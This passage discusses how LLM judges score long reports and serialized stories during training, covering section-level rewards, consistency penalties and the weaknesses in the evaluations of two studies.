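Scoring each section separately makes it easier to tell which one was good, but averaging the scores can reward a report whose sections contradict each other. Suppose the bus report has two sections, and a judge scores each alone from 0 to 10. In draft A, one section shows in detail that the route loses £200,000 a year, and the other explains equally well how to spend the route's annual profit. Both score 9, so the draft averages 9. In draft B, both sections treat the route as loss-making, but they are written more plainly and score 8 each, so training on the average favours draft A.

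A consistency term could subtract a penalty, λ, for each pair of sections that conflict:

reward = average section score − λ × (number of conflicting pairs)

Draft B now wins if λ is greater than 1. To calculate the penalty, the judge has to compare the claims in each section with the claims in every other section. A report with six sections of 40 claims each has 15 pairs of sections, which gives 24,000 pairs of claims. Even a perfect check of these pairs would not reveal missing evidence, such as the cost information left out of the bus report.

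Xu and colleagues' method scores one section at a time but gives the judge the earlier sections as context. The model writes eight versions of the next section, all following the same earlier text. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores each version from 0 to 5 on fit with the section's title, coherence with the earlier text, and relevance to the question. The reward is the average of the three scores. If the judge lowered a version's coherence score from 5 to 2 because of a contradiction, its reward would fall by one point.

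It is less clear whether the judge would do so. The paper says that the coherence score covers consistency with the earlier text, but the prompt only asks whether the logic is smooth and the transition from the context natural. A judge could answer the second question by reading only the passage where the new section joins the earlier text. The method also doesn't reward or penalize a section for its effect on later sections, so an introduction gets no direct reward for making the conclusion easier to follow.

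On DeepResearch Bench, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 38.8 out of 100 with this method and 36.0 with one reward for the whole report. Removing the coherence criterion lowered the score to 36.0, but removing either of the other two criteria lowered it by a similar amount (to 35.0 and 36.4).

A test on a smaller model supports the idea that a single score is a poor training signal. The model scored 34.2 when the researchers trained every section on the sum of the section scores, and 35.6 when they trained each section on its own score. Some faults that remain after training with one score per document may therefore come from how training uses the score, even if the judge detects them.

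The same Gemini model supplied the training rewards and evaluated the results, though a second judge ranked the methods in the same order in a limited check. Three people also ranked reports on 100 questions by overall quality, without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred the new method to the single reward in 56% of comparisons, a small lead for 100 questions. The paper's average ranks (1.84 for the new method, 2.41 for the single reward and 2.72 for the untrained model) can't all be right, because the average ranks of three reports must add up to 6. The published win rates imply 1.84, 2.00 and 2.16, which is a smaller advantage for the new method. The researchers take the human rankings as a sign of better organisation, but they didn't ask the annotators to judge organisation separately.

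Wan and Chen trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write stories chapter by chapter, using a reward that includes a judge's score for how consistent each new chapter is with the earlier ones. The judge's instructions cap this score at 4 out of 10 if there is an explicit contradiction, and exclude things like lies and dreams, which only look like contradictions. Consistency makes up a quarter of the reward, writing quality another quarter, and how accurately the model updates its notes on the story the remaining half. A chapter outside the permitted length gets no reward.

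Over 48 training steps, contradictions fell from 15.6 to 12.1 per 10,000 words, and writing quality rose from 4.8 to 5.2 out of 10. Contradictions had risen to 16.8 at step 16, so part of the later fall may be noise. The experiment used one training run and 20 test prompts, and Wan and Chen don't claim that the gains extend to longer stories. They also didn't do a comparison run without the consistency score, so the improvement could have come from the better notes.

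Of these studies of current language models, only this one directly measured a global fault before and after training. But the judge that counted the contradictions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, belongs to the same family as the training judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The human evaluations of LongWriter-Zero and of Xu and colleagues' method measured overall quality, so there is very little independent evidence on whether training with judges' scores improves the organisation of long texts. Researchers could get a much clearer answer by training one model with a consistency score and another without it, then having readers count the contradictions in both models' stories.
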